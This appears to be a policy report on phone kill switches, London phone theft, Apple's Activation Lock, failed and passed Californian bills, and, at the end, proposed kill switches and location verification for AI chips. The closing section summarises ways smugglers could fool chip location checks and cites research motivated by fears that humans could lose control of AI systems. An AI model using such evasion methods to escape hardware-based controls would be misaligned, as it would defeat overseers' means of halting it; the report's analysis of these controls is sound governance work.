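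Thieves' reactions to the lock could distort this comparison. If they switched from iPhones to Samsungs, the gap between the two would exaggerate the lock's benefit, and if they stopped stealing phones altogether, the gap would hide it. Comparing locked and unlocked phones of the same model would not be enough either, because a thief can't tell them apart. Researchers would also need to compare total thefts in cities where iPhones were common and cities where they were rare.

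Measuring the effect of the laws would be much harder because manufacturers sold essentially the same phones in states with and without them. If California's law made phones safer everywhere, comparing California with states that had no law would show no difference, just as it would if the law had done nothing. Researchers would instead have to find out what manufacturers would have sold without the law, perhaps from internal plans that show when each company decided to add a lock and why.

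## Why do British police now want stronger blocking?

Phone theft returned to London even though almost every iPhone there had a lock. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024 and 71,867 in 2025 (*Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low*, 2026). The 2015 total was about 70,000, though the police may have counted differently then. The newspaper The National put the 2024 figure at 70,262 but also reported a 12 percent fall in 2025.

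Gary Davis, a senior legal director at Apple, told MPs at a House of Commons hearing on phone theft on 3 June 2025 that 91 percent of the company's British users had Activation Lock on. The transcript is published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025).

In the earlier example of a thief's arithmetic, locks on nine in ten phones cut the average value of a stolen phone to $94. But Darren Scates, the Met's chief technology officer, told the same hearing that stolen phones were selling on London's streets for £300 to £400. The example assumed that locks were unbreakable and parts were cheap, and at least one of those assumptions must have been wrong.

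Commander James Conway, who led the Met's work on phone theft, said phones were involved in about half of London's robberies and two thirds of its thefts. Some gangs that had dealt almost exclusively in drugs had switched to phones, and he agreed that sentences for phone theft were much lighter than for drug dealing.

### Where the stolen phones went

Around mid-2024, the Met gave Apple and Google the IMEIs of about 4,000 stolen phones and asked where they had reconnected. Scates said that about 75 percent had gone abroad, with 28 percent to Algeria and 28 percent to China or Hong Kong. Most networks in North Africa and the Far East do not use the GSMA's list of stolen phones, and he estimated that the list covers only about 10 percent of the world's operators.

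Phones from London can also be worth more in China than at home, because they lack the restrictions the Chinese government imposes on phones sold there, according to The National's *Apple global security change ‘protects phones from being stolen’* (2026). Detectives found that one gang paid street thieves up to £300 a handset and that some phones sold for up to $5,000 in China, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met dismantles suspected smuggling gang in UK's largest phone theft crackdown*. Thieves wrapped phones in foil to block their signals and passed them quickly to middlemen, who sent them abroad as freight or with couriers carrying a handful each.

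Three men from one network later pleaded guilty to handling stolen goods. The Metropolitan Police's *Three plead guilty following major Met mobile phone theft investigation* reports that the network exported up to 40,000 phones to China in 2024 and 2025, or around 40 percent of all phones stolen in London in that period. But 40,000 is only 26 percent of the thefts the Met recorded over those two years, so the 40 percent figure must refer to a shorter period or be an overestimate.

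### Whole phones or parts?

A blocked phone's parts keep most of their value, so the case for stronger blocking depends on whether buyers of stolen phones resell them whole or strip them for parts.

The police argued that most stolen phones were reused whole rather than broken up for parts. In October 2025 the Commons committee wrote to the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, citing a Met figure that 78 percent of stolen devices later connected to overseas networks (Paul, *Tech giants 'not doing enough' to combat phone theft, MPs warn*). The MPs found it "telling" that the companies insisted, "without any evidence to support this assertion", that the phones were going for parts.

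The Metropolitan Police's most detailed figures, from *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts*, cover 4,177 stolen iPhones. Of these, 70 percent had Activation Lock on and 84 percent later connected to Apple's network. Even if the 30 percent without the lock all reconnected, the remaining 54 percent must have been locked phones. So at least 77 percent of the locked phones (54 out of every 70) reconnected.

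Activation Lock may still have blocked some of the phones counted in the 84 percent, because even a locked iPhone contacts Apple's server during set-up. A dealer in Algeria, for example, might have switched one on, seen the lock screen and sold the phone for parts. The Met acknowledged that it was still working with Apple to understand the data. Conway went further at the hearing, saying that around 75 percent of the exported phones in the sample were "reconnected and utilised overseas", but he did not explain how the police could tell that people were using them. Scates said that analysts were still working out the split between live phones and parts.

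Apple's evidence was weaker still. The company said in its *Written Evidence* (2025) that a phone's parts can sometimes be worth more than the phone, and that repairers pay extra for genuine ones. It cited its own experience but gave no figures. Dion Price, the head of Trustonic, estimated that only 7 to 9 percent of stolen phones worldwide end up as parts. He has a commercial interest in a low figure because Trustonic sells remote phone locking to carriers and lenders.

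Street prices don't settle whether stolen phones are mostly sold whole or for parts, since Price also said that a screen from an expensive iPhone can fetch several hundred dollars. Better evidence came in 2026, when the police described illicit software that thieves used to reset locked iPhones, a step that isn't needed to sell a screen. Whole phones were probably the larger part of the trade, though the 78 percent figure can't show how much larger.

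Apple was right, however, that a phone nobody can reactivate will probably be stripped for parts. In October 2024, Apple extended Activation Lock to parts. An iPhone under repair now detects certain parts from a locked phone, and the customer is told. The parts still work in another iPhone of the same model, but some features are impaired, so the parts lose only some of their value.

### The cloud-level block

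From October 2023 the Met asked Apple and Google for a cloud-level block, which would deny a reported phone access to their online services anywhere in the world. A victim would report the theft and give the phone's IMEI number, which would go on a shared list. When somebody tried to set the phone up, the company's server would find the number on the list and refuse the setup.

Much of the system needed for stronger blocking already existed. The Met was sending the IMEIs it received to the British networks, and the GSMA had agreed to share such data with Apple and Google. Davis confirmed that Apple's servers already check a phone's IMEI during activation.

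| | Activation Lock | Cloud-level block |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The phone's link to the owner's account | A theft report that puts the IMEI on a list |
| Preparation by the owner | Find My must be on before the theft | None |
| Who can lift it | Anyone with the owner's password | Whoever controls the list or the servers |
| Thief who gets the password | Can set the phone up | Still can't use the phone |
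| Thief who changes the IMEI | Still needs the password | May escape the block |
| Main danger to owners | A forgotten or stolen password | A false report |

The owner would still normally start the process by reporting the theft, and Scates said the process need not involve the police. But the company would block the phone because its IMEI was on a list, and the owner could not lift the block with a password alone.

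Experts at the hearing disagreed about how much this would help. Katarina Zotovic, a digital forensics analyst at the security consultancy S-RM, called it a useful second layer but did not expect a "step change" in theft. She also worried that gangs facing strong demand might respond to a lower price per phone by stealing more, so stolen phones might have to be made completely worthless. A gang that needs a certain income might do this, but a street thief who earns less for the same risk has more reason to stop.

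Price wanted a more ambitious system, in which phones entering Britain would go on a national register so that they could be locked beneath the operating system. Owners would be included unless they opted out. He told MPs that California's mandate had cut theft by about half, and that the effect then faded because no central body ran the system. He offered no data for this, and much of the fall in thefts in San Francisco came before the law applied to any phone.

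### What the companies told MPs

Davis's main objection was that the person reporting a phone stolen might not own it. He said more than 1,000 people a month impersonated Apple customers to obtain their data or have their accounts deleted, sometimes for blackmail. He was more open to acting on reports from the police, and said Apple was considering how to enable IMEI blocking. The decision was up to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and his executive team.

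The Met had already asked Vodafone about abuse. Vodafone said it saw no significant misuse of British network blocking and could unblock a phone that was blocked by mistake. But a network block leaves a phone working over Wi-Fi, whereas a cloud-level block could leave it almost useless. A blackmailer or a controlling partner would gain more from triggering the stronger block, so abuse might become more common.

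Google objected to using the IMEI as the identifier for blocking. Simon Wingrove, a software engineering manager there, said that Google could already cut off a stolen phone through the owner's Google account, while the IMEI was a matter between customer and carrier. Carriers had built the GSMA's database for their own use, and the industry would have to agree that it was safe to use for something else. Martin Wrigley, an MP who had written a stolen-phone system for the network Orange 30 years earlier, replied that the companies could use both methods. Wingrove did not dispute that this was technically possible.

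He also conceded that people were reusing stolen Android phones despite factory reset protection, Android's equivalent of Activation Lock, which is on by default. Google had strengthened it in the latest version of Android and planned to do so again in the next.

Samsung had less to say about blocking because its phones run Google's operating system. Its representative, Nabil Ahmed, described a feature that locks the screen when it detects that the phone has been snatched, but accepted that this protected the phone at the time of the theft and did not stop someone from shipping and resetting it. Samsung (2025) later told the committee that its device security team had more than 250 specialists and that it had sent security advice to 40 million customers in Britain.

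Kit Malthouse, a former policing minister, suspected a commercial motive. Victims and insurers spent about £50 million a year replacing phones stolen in London, and the companies could also earn money from services on the stolen phones. Davis rejected this. The sum is tiny beside the $31 billion Apple spent on research and development in its 2024 financial year, although worldwide replacement sales would be far higher. The incentive existed, as it did for the American carriers with their insurance income, but nobody produced evidence that it had influenced a decision.

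Davis complained in turn that the Met rarely asked Apple about individual stolen phones. The Met said it shared every IMEI it received. Both could be true, since the Met was sending the IMEIs to the networks.

### The deadline and Apple's change

The government left the negotiations largely to the police. It held a summit on phone theft in February 2025, but a follow-up planned for that May did not take place. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, agreed in a parliamentary answer in March 2026 that keeping stolen phones off cloud services could lower their value, and said the Met was leading the talks with technology companies (Parallel Parliament, *Mobile Phones*, 2026).

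That month the Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, threatened to ask for legislation unless the companies acted. His original deadline was 1 June, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met officers target phone thieves in Friday night operation*. The Met then wrote to Apple, Google and Samsung, giving them until 5 June to report progress. It wanted extra identity checks and time delays before anyone could reset a phone, measures to stop the sale of parts without matching serial numbers, and the ability to block phones globally.

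The following week the Met and Apple announced an agreement. The police would share the identifiers of stolen phones, and the two would track whether those phones reappeared, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*. The Met also said Apple had made a "global change to its security system", but did not explain the change.

The public part of the change was that Apple had turned on Stolen Device Protection by default in iOS 26.4, a version of the iPhone's software. MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* (2026) explains that Apple created the feature after thieves began watching people type their passcodes before stealing their phones. A thief with the passcode could turn off Find My, which also turned off Activation Lock.

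The feature makes the passcode much less useful to a thief. Away from familiar places such as home or work, the phone requires the owner's face or fingerprint before anyone can view saved passwords or erase it. Changing the account password requires that check twice, an hour apart, which gives the owner time to mark the phone as lost. These rules appear in Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone*.

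A year earlier, Davis had told MPs that owners needed to understand the feature before turning it on. His wife had dropped her iPhone and broken its face-recognition camera, and would have had to go home to unlock it. About 55 percent of eligible British devices had the feature on at the time. A blog post, *iOS 26.4*, objected that the new default was really a prompt with a large button to accept and small text to decline. The blogger planned to decline for fear of being locked out.

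Rowley said Apple believed it had "cracked" the engineering problem posed by the illicit reset software, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple working with British police to tackle iPhone theft*. Neither Apple nor the Met gave technical details.

These changes made the owner-controlled lock harder to defeat, which is different from the cloud-level block the Met had requested. The announcement described the shared identifiers as intelligence for tracking phones and included no commitment from Apple to block activation of every phone the police listed.

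### Did the change reduce theft?

Rowley said that the share of stolen phones reactivated abroad had fallen from around 80 percent to 20 percent or less, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide*. If so, Apple's change was very effective. But the new figure covers only recently stolen phones, some of which may have been reactivated later. The Met says gangs can export and resell a phone within days, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The older figure may also have included locked phones that only contacted Apple's server.

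The number of phone thefts and robberies recorded by the Met also fell, from 49,136 in January to August 2025 to 39,793 in the same months of 2026, a drop of 19 percent. The Met called this a four-year low, although it recorded more in August 2026 (3,963) than in August 2022 (3,311).

Apple probably did not cause most of this decline. Thefts had already fallen 12 percent in 2025, before the new default. The Met was also using drones, fast electric bikes and live facial recognition against thieves, and raiding shops it suspected of buying stolen phones. It arrested more than 700 people in September 2026, too late to affect these figures.

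The pattern of the fall across London suggests that policing was the cause. From January to May, London had about 6,700 fewer offences than a year earlier, and Westminster accounted for about 4,500 of that drop. Offences fell 46 percent there but only about 10 percent in the rest of London. Apple's change applied everywhere, whereas the mayor, Sadiq Khan, had paid for twice as many officers in the West End, the busy district at Westminster's centre. The lock could still have mattered more in Westminster if thieves there particularly wanted iPhones for export.

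The timing does not suggest a large effect either. Thefts were down 21 percent in the first five months of 2026, and the Met's totals imply a fall of about 16 percent for June to August, when more iPhones should have had the update. Thefts were already declining in the summer of 2025, so the later fall is measured against a lower base. A delayed effect is also possible, because thieves may not change their habits until dealers pay them less.

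Figures for each make of phone would help separate the two causes and show whether thieves were moving to Android phones. Google said it had expanded the protections that are on by default on British phones, and Samsung was working with the Home Office on similar measures.

### Tricking and threatening victims

In October 2026 the Met reported early signs that criminals were responding to better security by trying to obtain victims' passwords. The criminals contacted victims on their other devices, posing as trusted organisations, and asked for the account details that would unlock the stolen phone, and some used threats.

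Apple's evidence of June 2025 had already described this tactic of sending victims deceptive and aggressive messages. The tactic becomes more attractive as software tricks stop working, because the password is then the main way left to open the phone.

A cloud-level block would make the password alone useless. Criminals might then pressure victims to withdraw the theft report, but whoever ran the list could require a delay or an identity check before lifting the block.

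### Where legislation stands

Rowley still wanted a law after the agreement with Apple. He asked the home secretary to make all phone companies publish data on stolen devices and reconnections. The Met also asked the Home Office to begin preparing minimum technical standards that would make any phone stolen in Britain "effectively unusable". It cited a poll in which 83 percent of people backed permanent blocking. The Met admitted that such standards were complex, but wanted them ready in case the industry failed to deliver.

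By October the government had not committed to either proposal. The Met still said ministers should consider legislation, while Jones promised to keep working with the police and phone companies. The new police powers she mentioned were for searching premises quickly when a stolen item's electronic location was known, and put no duty on manufacturers.

Publishing the data would be the easier of the two demands to meet, and it could settle much of the argument about parts. Apple can tell from its servers whether a phone has only requested activation or completed it. If the company published counts of both for stolen phones, anyone could see how many locked iPhones went back into use.

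## Why was owner-controlled disabling accepted?

American campaigners had used a survey in much the same way twelve years before the Met did. In February 2014 William Duckworth, who taught statistics at Creighton University, hired the polling company ResearchNow to survey 1,200 smartphone users about kill switches. According to CIO Australia, 99 percent thought carriers should let all customers disable a stolen phone, 83 percent expected a kill switch to reduce theft, and 93 percent thought owners should not have to pay extra for one. Duckworth compared using a kill switch to cancelling a stolen credit card.

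### What the polls asked

It is hard to object to a free option to disable a stolen phone. Duckworth's published results include no drawback for respondents to weigh against it, such as a hacker triggering the switch, and no question about whether the state should require the feature. Some press coverage, such as Lamb's *Survey* in the San Francisco Examiner, still reported that a majority of the public backed laws requiring kill switches, although respondents had said only that carriers should offer them.

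The 99 percent result also doesn't show whether people preferred Apple's arrangement, in which the owner's password controls the lock, to one that a carrier ran for them. Duckworth, in an interview with the radio station KIOS (2014), imagined calling Verizon or AT&T and having the company "flip a switch". An owner who pictured it that way might have been just as happy with IMEI blocking, which carriers already offered.

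Duckworth published the results in March 2014. Despite the high figure, SB 962 failed in the California Senate on 24 April.

In the Met's poll of May 2026, 83 percent of respondents backed permanently blocking stolen phones, a stronger measure than the customer option Duckworth's respondents had approved. (Duckworth's own 83 percent were predicting less theft, so the matching figures are a coincidence.) The polling company Yonder questioned 1,109 adults online on 20 and 21 May and weighted the answers to represent the country, according to the Metropolitan Police. People in Britain apparently did not insist that the owner be able to reverse the block. But the Met did not publish the wording of the question, and some respondents may have taken "permanent" to mean for as long as a thief had the phone.

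The questions in both polls described a phone that had already been stolen, so respondents didn't have to consider how a company would know it was stolen. The difficulty of knowing this was Apple's main objection to the cloud-level block, and neither poll shows how people would have answered if the question had mentioned false reports.

### The $2.6 billion estimate

Duckworth also estimated that kill switches could save American consumers up to $2.6 billion a year. If theft almost ended, consumers would no longer have to spend about $580 million a year replacing stolen phones, and they could save about $2 billion more by switching from their carriers' premium insurance to basic cover from companies such as Apple and SquareTrade (Latin Post, *Smartphone 'Kill Switch' Technology Could Save Consumers $2.6 Billion Per Year*, 2014). The insurance figure assumed that about half of owners would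 switch, and more than half had told Duckworth they would if theft were no longer a concern (Smith, *Consumers Save $2.5 Billion A Year*, Huffington Post).

Duckworth raised the total to $3.4 billion in July, after Consumer Reports published its higher estimate of thefts for 2013. The new figures appear in Creighton University's *Study shows kill switch in mobile phones could save consumers* (2014).

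| | March 2014 | July 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Phones stolen in a year | 1.6 million | 3.1 million |
| Spending on replacements, nearly all saved | $580 million | $1.1 billion |
| Spending on premium insurance | $4.8 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Saving from cheaper insurance | $2 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Total saving | $2.6 billion | $3.4 billion |

Dividing the replacement bill by the number of stolen phones gives about $360 a phone in both versions. Duckworth seems to have assumed that every victim bought a new phone at that price. But insured victims paid only a deductible and the insurer covered the rest out of premiums, so the total probably counts some of the same money twice.

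The $2 billion insurance saving also looks high. If half of customers switched to basic cover, they would have been paying roughly $2.4 billion of the $4.8 billion in premiums, so basic cover would have to cost a sixth as much to save them $2 billion. Carriers charged $7 to $11 a month, which means the basic plan would have to cost less than $2. If 60 percent switched, it could cost just under a third of the old price, which is more believable but still cheap.

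Theft did not come close to ending, either. Consumer Reports estimated that thieves stole one million fewer phones in 2014 than in 2013. At about $355 a phone, kill switches would have saved consumers about $355 million even if they had caused the whole drop. Owners still faced two thirds of the old risk, so they had much less reason to drop their theft insurance. If none did, the total saving would have been about a tenth of Duckworth's $3.4 billion.

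Most of the estimated saving was also a transfer from one group to another. Creighton University acknowledged that it would come "at the expense of insurance and wireless industry profits". That made the estimate useful to campaigners who suspected the carriers of protecting their insurance income. Lamb reported that CTIA's Jamie Hastings called the accusation that the industry profited from theft "insulting and completely erroneous", but executives from two phone insurers, Asurion and Assurant, sat on CTIA's board. Asurion fairly pointed out that locking a missing phone doesn't return it, so the owner still has to replace it.

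### How many owners kept the lock on

People can approve of an option in a survey and never use it. In November 2013, two months after Activation Lock came out, Gascón's office asked people on social media whether they had turned on the lock. Of the 313 iPhone users who replied, 245 (78 percent) said they had, according to a report carried by MacSurfer. Cult of Mac called it a very small poll. The sample was also skewed, because people who answer a district attorney's questions about phone theft are probably more worried about it than most. Gascón used the result to argue that the lock should be on unless the owner opted out.

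Far fewer people installed protection themselves. In Consumer Reports' *Privacy Experiences and Attitudes Survey* (2015), only 10 percent of consumers said they had installed software that could erase their phone remotely, although such software was often free. In a separate survey published that year, Consumer Reports found that only 46 percent of phone owners locked their screen with a four-digit PIN or something stronger.

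The lock had been on by default for more than a decade when Apple reported that 91 percent of its British users had it on. The share was 70 percent among stolen iPhones that the Metropolitan Police had examined, but thieves may have turned some of those locks off.

Many British owners seem not to know that they have a lock. In an Opinium survey of 2,000 adults for the comparison site Uswitch, fewer than one in ten of those who knew about phone security features said they had enabled remote locking or wiping, Mobile News reported. Only 22 percent of theft victims had locked or wiped their phone remotely afterwards. Both figures are hard to reconcile with Apple's 91 percent unless most people don't think of a default setting as something they turned on.

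These surveys covered different features in different years and countries, so they can't show exactly how much the default matters. They do suggest that most owners accepted the lock simply by not turning it off. A better measure would be the share of Californian buyers who declined the lock when their phone prompted them, but no manufacturer seems to have published it.

### The decryption bill of 2016

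In January 2016, two years after SB 962, California Assembly member Jim Cooper, a former sheriff's deputy (Fortune, 2016), introduced AB 1681, another bill about what companies must be able to do to a customer's phone. The bill had sponsors from both parties and used the kill-switch law's definition of a smartphone.

The first version of California's AB 1681 would have required makers or operating-system providers to be able to decrypt and unlock every smartphone made from 2017 onward and sold in the state, with a penalty of $2,500 for each phone they knowingly sold without that ability. By the end of March, Cooper had softened the bill. The amended *AB 1681* (California Legislature, 2016) would have fined a company $2,500 each time it failed to decrypt a phone under a state court order. The company could not have passed the penalty on to customers, and only the attorney general or a district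 attorney could have sued to collect it.

Cooper was responding to a change Apple made in 2014. Until then, police with a court order could ask the company to extract the data from a locked iPhone. Starting with iOS 8, iPhones encrypted nearly all their data by default, and Apple no longer had a key. The Manhattan district attorney's office could not carry out 111 search warrants for iPhones between September 2014 and October 2015, according to *AB 1681* (2016), a staff analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

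Supporters of Cooper's bill included the California Peace Officers' Association and the California Police Chiefs Association. The police chiefs, who had also supported SB 962, complained that a warrant to search an encrypted phone was "as useful as a search warrant for a brick". Supporters could also point to victims. The bill's opening findings describe the trafficking of children and the December 2015 mass shooting in San Bernardino, in which 14 people died. The FBI had gone to court to make Apple help unlock an iPhone one of the attackers had used, but dropped the case in March 2016 after someone else unlocked the phone.

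AB 1681 drew much broader opposition than SB 962 had faced at the end. Apple and Google, which had withdrawn their objections to the kill switch, opposed AB 1681. So did CTIA, EFF, the ACLU of California, the state's chamber of commerce, its bankers' association and a gun owners' group. A coalition of technology companies argued that nobody can build a back door that only one party can use. EFF had made nearly the same argument against the kill switch in 2014, with far fewer allies.

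The coalition also warned that the new bill, AB 1681, would undo SB 962 because the kill switch depended on strong encryption. It credited the kill switch with the fall in thefts that Consumer Reports had estimated. The warning was partly right. Activation Lock relies on a record on Apple's servers, so Apple could have kept the lock on a phone whose data it could decrypt. But a tool that opens a phone without its passcode might give a thief the owner's saved passwords, which could be enough to remove the lock.

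Committee staff also raised practical problems. The bill set no deadline for decrypting a phone, and a company might have to pay because a customer had installed encryption software the company had never seen. A criminal could escape the law by downloading such software.

The Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill on 12 April 2016. No other member seconded it, so it died without a vote, according to EFF. Members worried that the bill would weaken data security and place an unworkable duty on Californian companies, according to a Sacramento Bee report quoted in The Loop's *California phone decryption bill defeated* (2016).

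Public opinion doesn't explain this defeat very well. In February 2016 the Pew Research Center read 1,002 adults both the FBI's argument and Apple's, then asked whether Apple should unlock the San Bernardino iPhone. Fifty-one percent said it should and 38 percent said it should not, according to Pew Research Center's *February 18-21, 2016 Omnibus Final Topline* (2016). Even iPhone owners leaned towards unlocking, by 47 percent to 43, according to Pew Research Center's *More Support for Justice Department Than for Apple in Dispute* (2016), though that gap could be chance. People who wanted Apple to open one dead attacker's phone may not have wanted every phone to be openable. Still, the committee rejected a police bill when more people sided with the FBI than with Apple in a famous encryption case.

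### Kill-switch bills that stalled

Most kill-switch bills failed too. Legislators in six states introduced eleven for the 2014 session, but only Minnesota and California passed laws, according to ISRI's *Kill Switch Bills and Laws Spread in 2014* (2014), a summary by the scrap recycling industry's trade association. The number of states is more informative than the number of bills, because Minnesota's House and Senate versions count as two bills.

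Illinois's bill was one of the harshest. It would have required every new smartphone to have a way to make it "completely inoperable" if lost or stolen, and a carrier that served a phone without one would have had to insure it against theft. The official summary in Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3539* (2014) doesn't mention a right to opt out or a way for the owner to revive the phone. A Senate committee postponed the bill in March 2014, and it died when the legislative session ended the following January. In 2015, Representative Anna Moeller introduced a bill with the same summary (Illinois General Assembly, *Smart Phone Kill Switch Act*).

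New York also had a bill, with penalties of up to $3,000 per violation for companies that repeatedly broke the rules, according to *Varied “Kill Switch” Legislation Could Balkanize National Mobile Device Markets*. It had not become law by September 2014, although New York's attorney general, Schneiderman, was one of the campaign's two founders.

Senator Amy Klobuchar's office announced in February 2014 that the Major Cities Chiefs Association and members of the S.O.S. Initiative supported the federal bill. Both chambers sent it to committee that month, and it went no further. The 2015 version, which was closer to California's law, never got a committee vote. LegiScan's *Smartphone Theft Prevention Act of 2015* (2015) lists four sponsors, all Democrats, and Republicans controlled the Senate at the time.

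Most bills in Congress die in committee, so these failures are weak evidence that anyone disliked kill switches. By April 2015 the industry had also made its pledge, and California's law was about to take effect, which gave Congress less reason to act.

### Testing the explanations

SB 962 and AB 1681 were both Californian bills with police support and penalties of up to $2,500 per phone, so these features alone don't explain their different outcomes. Any explanation should also account for the federal bill of 2015, which failed despite having most of the features that might explain SB 962's success.

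| | SB 962 | Federal bill of 2015 | AB 1681 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the new power | The phone's owner | The account holder | Police with a court order, through the manufacturer |
| Can the owner opt out? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Victims | People robbed of their phones | People robbed of their phones | Victims of trafficking and terrorism |
| Police support | Yes | Yes, for the 2014 version | Yes |
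| What Apple already had | A lock that did most of what the bill required | The same lock | Phones designed so that Apple could not decrypt them |
| Who pays | Companies | Companies | Companies |
| Result | Became law | Died in committee | Died in committee |

Police support was not enough to pass a bill, since AB 1681 had it and still failed, as did the federal bill. It may have been necessary, because police and prosecutors had pushed for kill switches in both states that passed laws. They probably did the most to get legislators to consider the subject.

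Both bills were meant to help visible victims, but they differed in how those victims related to phone owners. Anybody with a smartphone could imagine being robbed of it, so the people who accepted the risks of a kill switch were the same people it was meant to protect. AB 1681 would have made every owner's phone less secure, mostly for the benefit of other people. This difference seems to be a better explanation for the kill switch's acceptance than sympathy for victims alone.

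Legislators also had a financial reason to like SB 962, which cost the state nothing. San Francisco's transit agency had reported a 77 percent fall in smartphone thefts after hiring more police officers, but a $1 million federal grant had paid for them, and the California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection doubted that other places could easily do the same. Requiring a lock left the expense to companies. AB 1681 did too, and even barred them from passing the penalties on to customers, but its costs fell differently within the industry. Carriers and insurers stood to lose from SB 962, while Apple, which had to supply the lock, had already paid to develop it. No large part of the industry could comply with AB 1681 so cheaply.

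The two Senate votes on SB 962 are the best evidence that existing technology mattered. The Senate rejected the bill, then passed it two weeks later, after Leno's amendments had satisfied Apple and Microsoft because the bill now required little more than they had built or planned. The victims, the police campaign, the owner's control and the right to opt out were the same at both votes. Some senators may also have changed their votes out of embarrassment, since a consumer group had named the Democrats who voted no.

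Minnesota's law, which required little beyond the industry's own pledge, fits the same explanation. Its rule for new phones does not specify who controls the lock, so owner control can't have been essential to every successful bill.

Owner control clearly separates SB 962 from AB 1681, and it fits one of the reasons committee members gave for rejecting the later bill. They feared that a way in for the police would weaken everybody's security. Their other reason, that companies could not realistically comply, has more to do with technology and cost. A more basic difference is that a kill switch stops people from using a phone, whereas AB 1681 would have let the police read what was on it, which many people mind much more. Comparing the two bills can't show how much each of these reasons mattered.

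The effect of the right to opt out is even harder to assess, because both SB 962 and the federal bill combined it with owner control. The opt-out gave legislators an answer to critics who said the state was forcing a feature on people. Few owners seem to have used it, and it did not win over EFF.

The cases suggest that police and prosecutors put kill switches on the agenda, and that the bills passed once the largest manufacturers could comply with products they already had or were preparing. Owner control probably helped make that possible, because companies could sell it to customers as protection. It is less clear that the public demanded owner control, given how many British people backed a permanent block.

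Britain offers the closest thing to a separate test of whether owner control matters. The Met is leading the push for a cloud-level block, the crime it targets has obvious victims, a poll found strong support, and Apple's servers already check the number the block would use. The proposal mainly lacks exclusive owner control over the lock. By October 2026, neither Apple nor the government had publicly committed to it. This is consistent with the view that owner control matters, though ministers may simply be slow.

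## What would a kill switch for AI chips be, and who proposes one?

A kill switch for an AI chip would let someone other than the chip's holder slow or stop the chip. Companies use these specialised processors in data centres to train and run AI models, and the American company Nvidia is the leading designer. The best-known American bill on controlling AI chips after export, the Chip Security Act, would require ways to detect whether a chip has ended up somewhere the export rules forbid, but it would not require a kill switch. Most of the people who propose kill switches are researchers.

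### Why governments want control after the sale

The United States restricts exports of its best AI chips to keep adversaries, above all China, from using them for military and surveillance purposes. The main difficulty is diversion, in which a lawfully exported chip reaches a forbidden buyer or country. A chip may pass through a server builder, a distributor and a small reseller before it gets to a data centre. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia generally isn't liable for those later sales unless it knows that a reseller intends to divert the chips. Avellar and Grunewald add that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the rules, has a small budget and outdated technology.

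*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, calls it "indisputable" that chips are reaching China and other unauthorized countries, but says the exact volume is unknown. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Vietnam Star mentions US Justice Department investigations into alleged smuggling rings that moved more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, but that figure covers only the cases investigators found.

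One criminal case shows why officials would like evidence from the chips themselves. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald recount the allegations, the real servers had already gone to China, so the men set up non-working replicas with the right labels and serial-number stickers for inspectors. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection.

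Some researchers also want a way to halt dangerous AI development. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) worry that AI could help people build biological weapons or launch cyberattacks, and that humans could lose control of AI systems. They see chips as a good place to intervene because chips, unlike data and algorithms, can't be copied and emailed, and because a few companies dominate the supply. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were high-end AI chips, so rules for them need have little effect on other electronics. The most advanced developers train their systems on tens of thousands of these chips or more, so disabling the chips would stop the training.

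Officials trying to catch smugglers mainly need to know where chips are, whereas officials who wanted to halt a training run would need to control the chips themselves.

### Location verification

The mildest mechanism only reports where a chip is. Each advanced AI chip holds its own secret cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with the key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange to work out how far away the chip could be. A non-working replica labeled with the chip's serial number could not produce the signature.

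The timing limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most about 100 kilometres of distance:

maximum distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, and the server is there too. If a chip's signed reply arrives after 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. It can't be in China, because even Hainan, the southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, and a chip there would need almost 20 milliseconds to reply. A reply after 30 milliseconds wouldn't show whether the chip is in China, because a nearby chip on a slow connection could take just as long.

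The check can therefore prove that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away. Any extra delay, including the time the chip takes to sign, counts against an honest owner, because each millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the limit. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that the check is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to a third of a millisecond. That is enough to tell Singapore from China, though perhaps not from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait.

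Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to cheat. A smuggler could send the traffic on a roundabout route, which lengthens the delay and hides where the chip is, or shorten the delay by using private fibre and very fast connections. Shortening the delay should work only against a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays, which are longer than the physical minimum. A system that applies the physical limit is much harder to fool, although a very strict one would allow 150 kilometres per millisecond instead of 100, because radio signals travel through air faster than light does through fibre. Someone who took over the server could falsify the timing, and someone who extracted the chip's secret key could have a computer near the server reply in the chip's place.

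The location check also fails when a chip is offline. A chip on a ship or in a warehouse can't reply, and neither can a smuggled chip whose new owner keeps it off the internet. A missing reply gives inspectors a reason to visit, but the chip may just be broken. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Faisal reports that Chinese companies have been remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Those chips would pass the location check.

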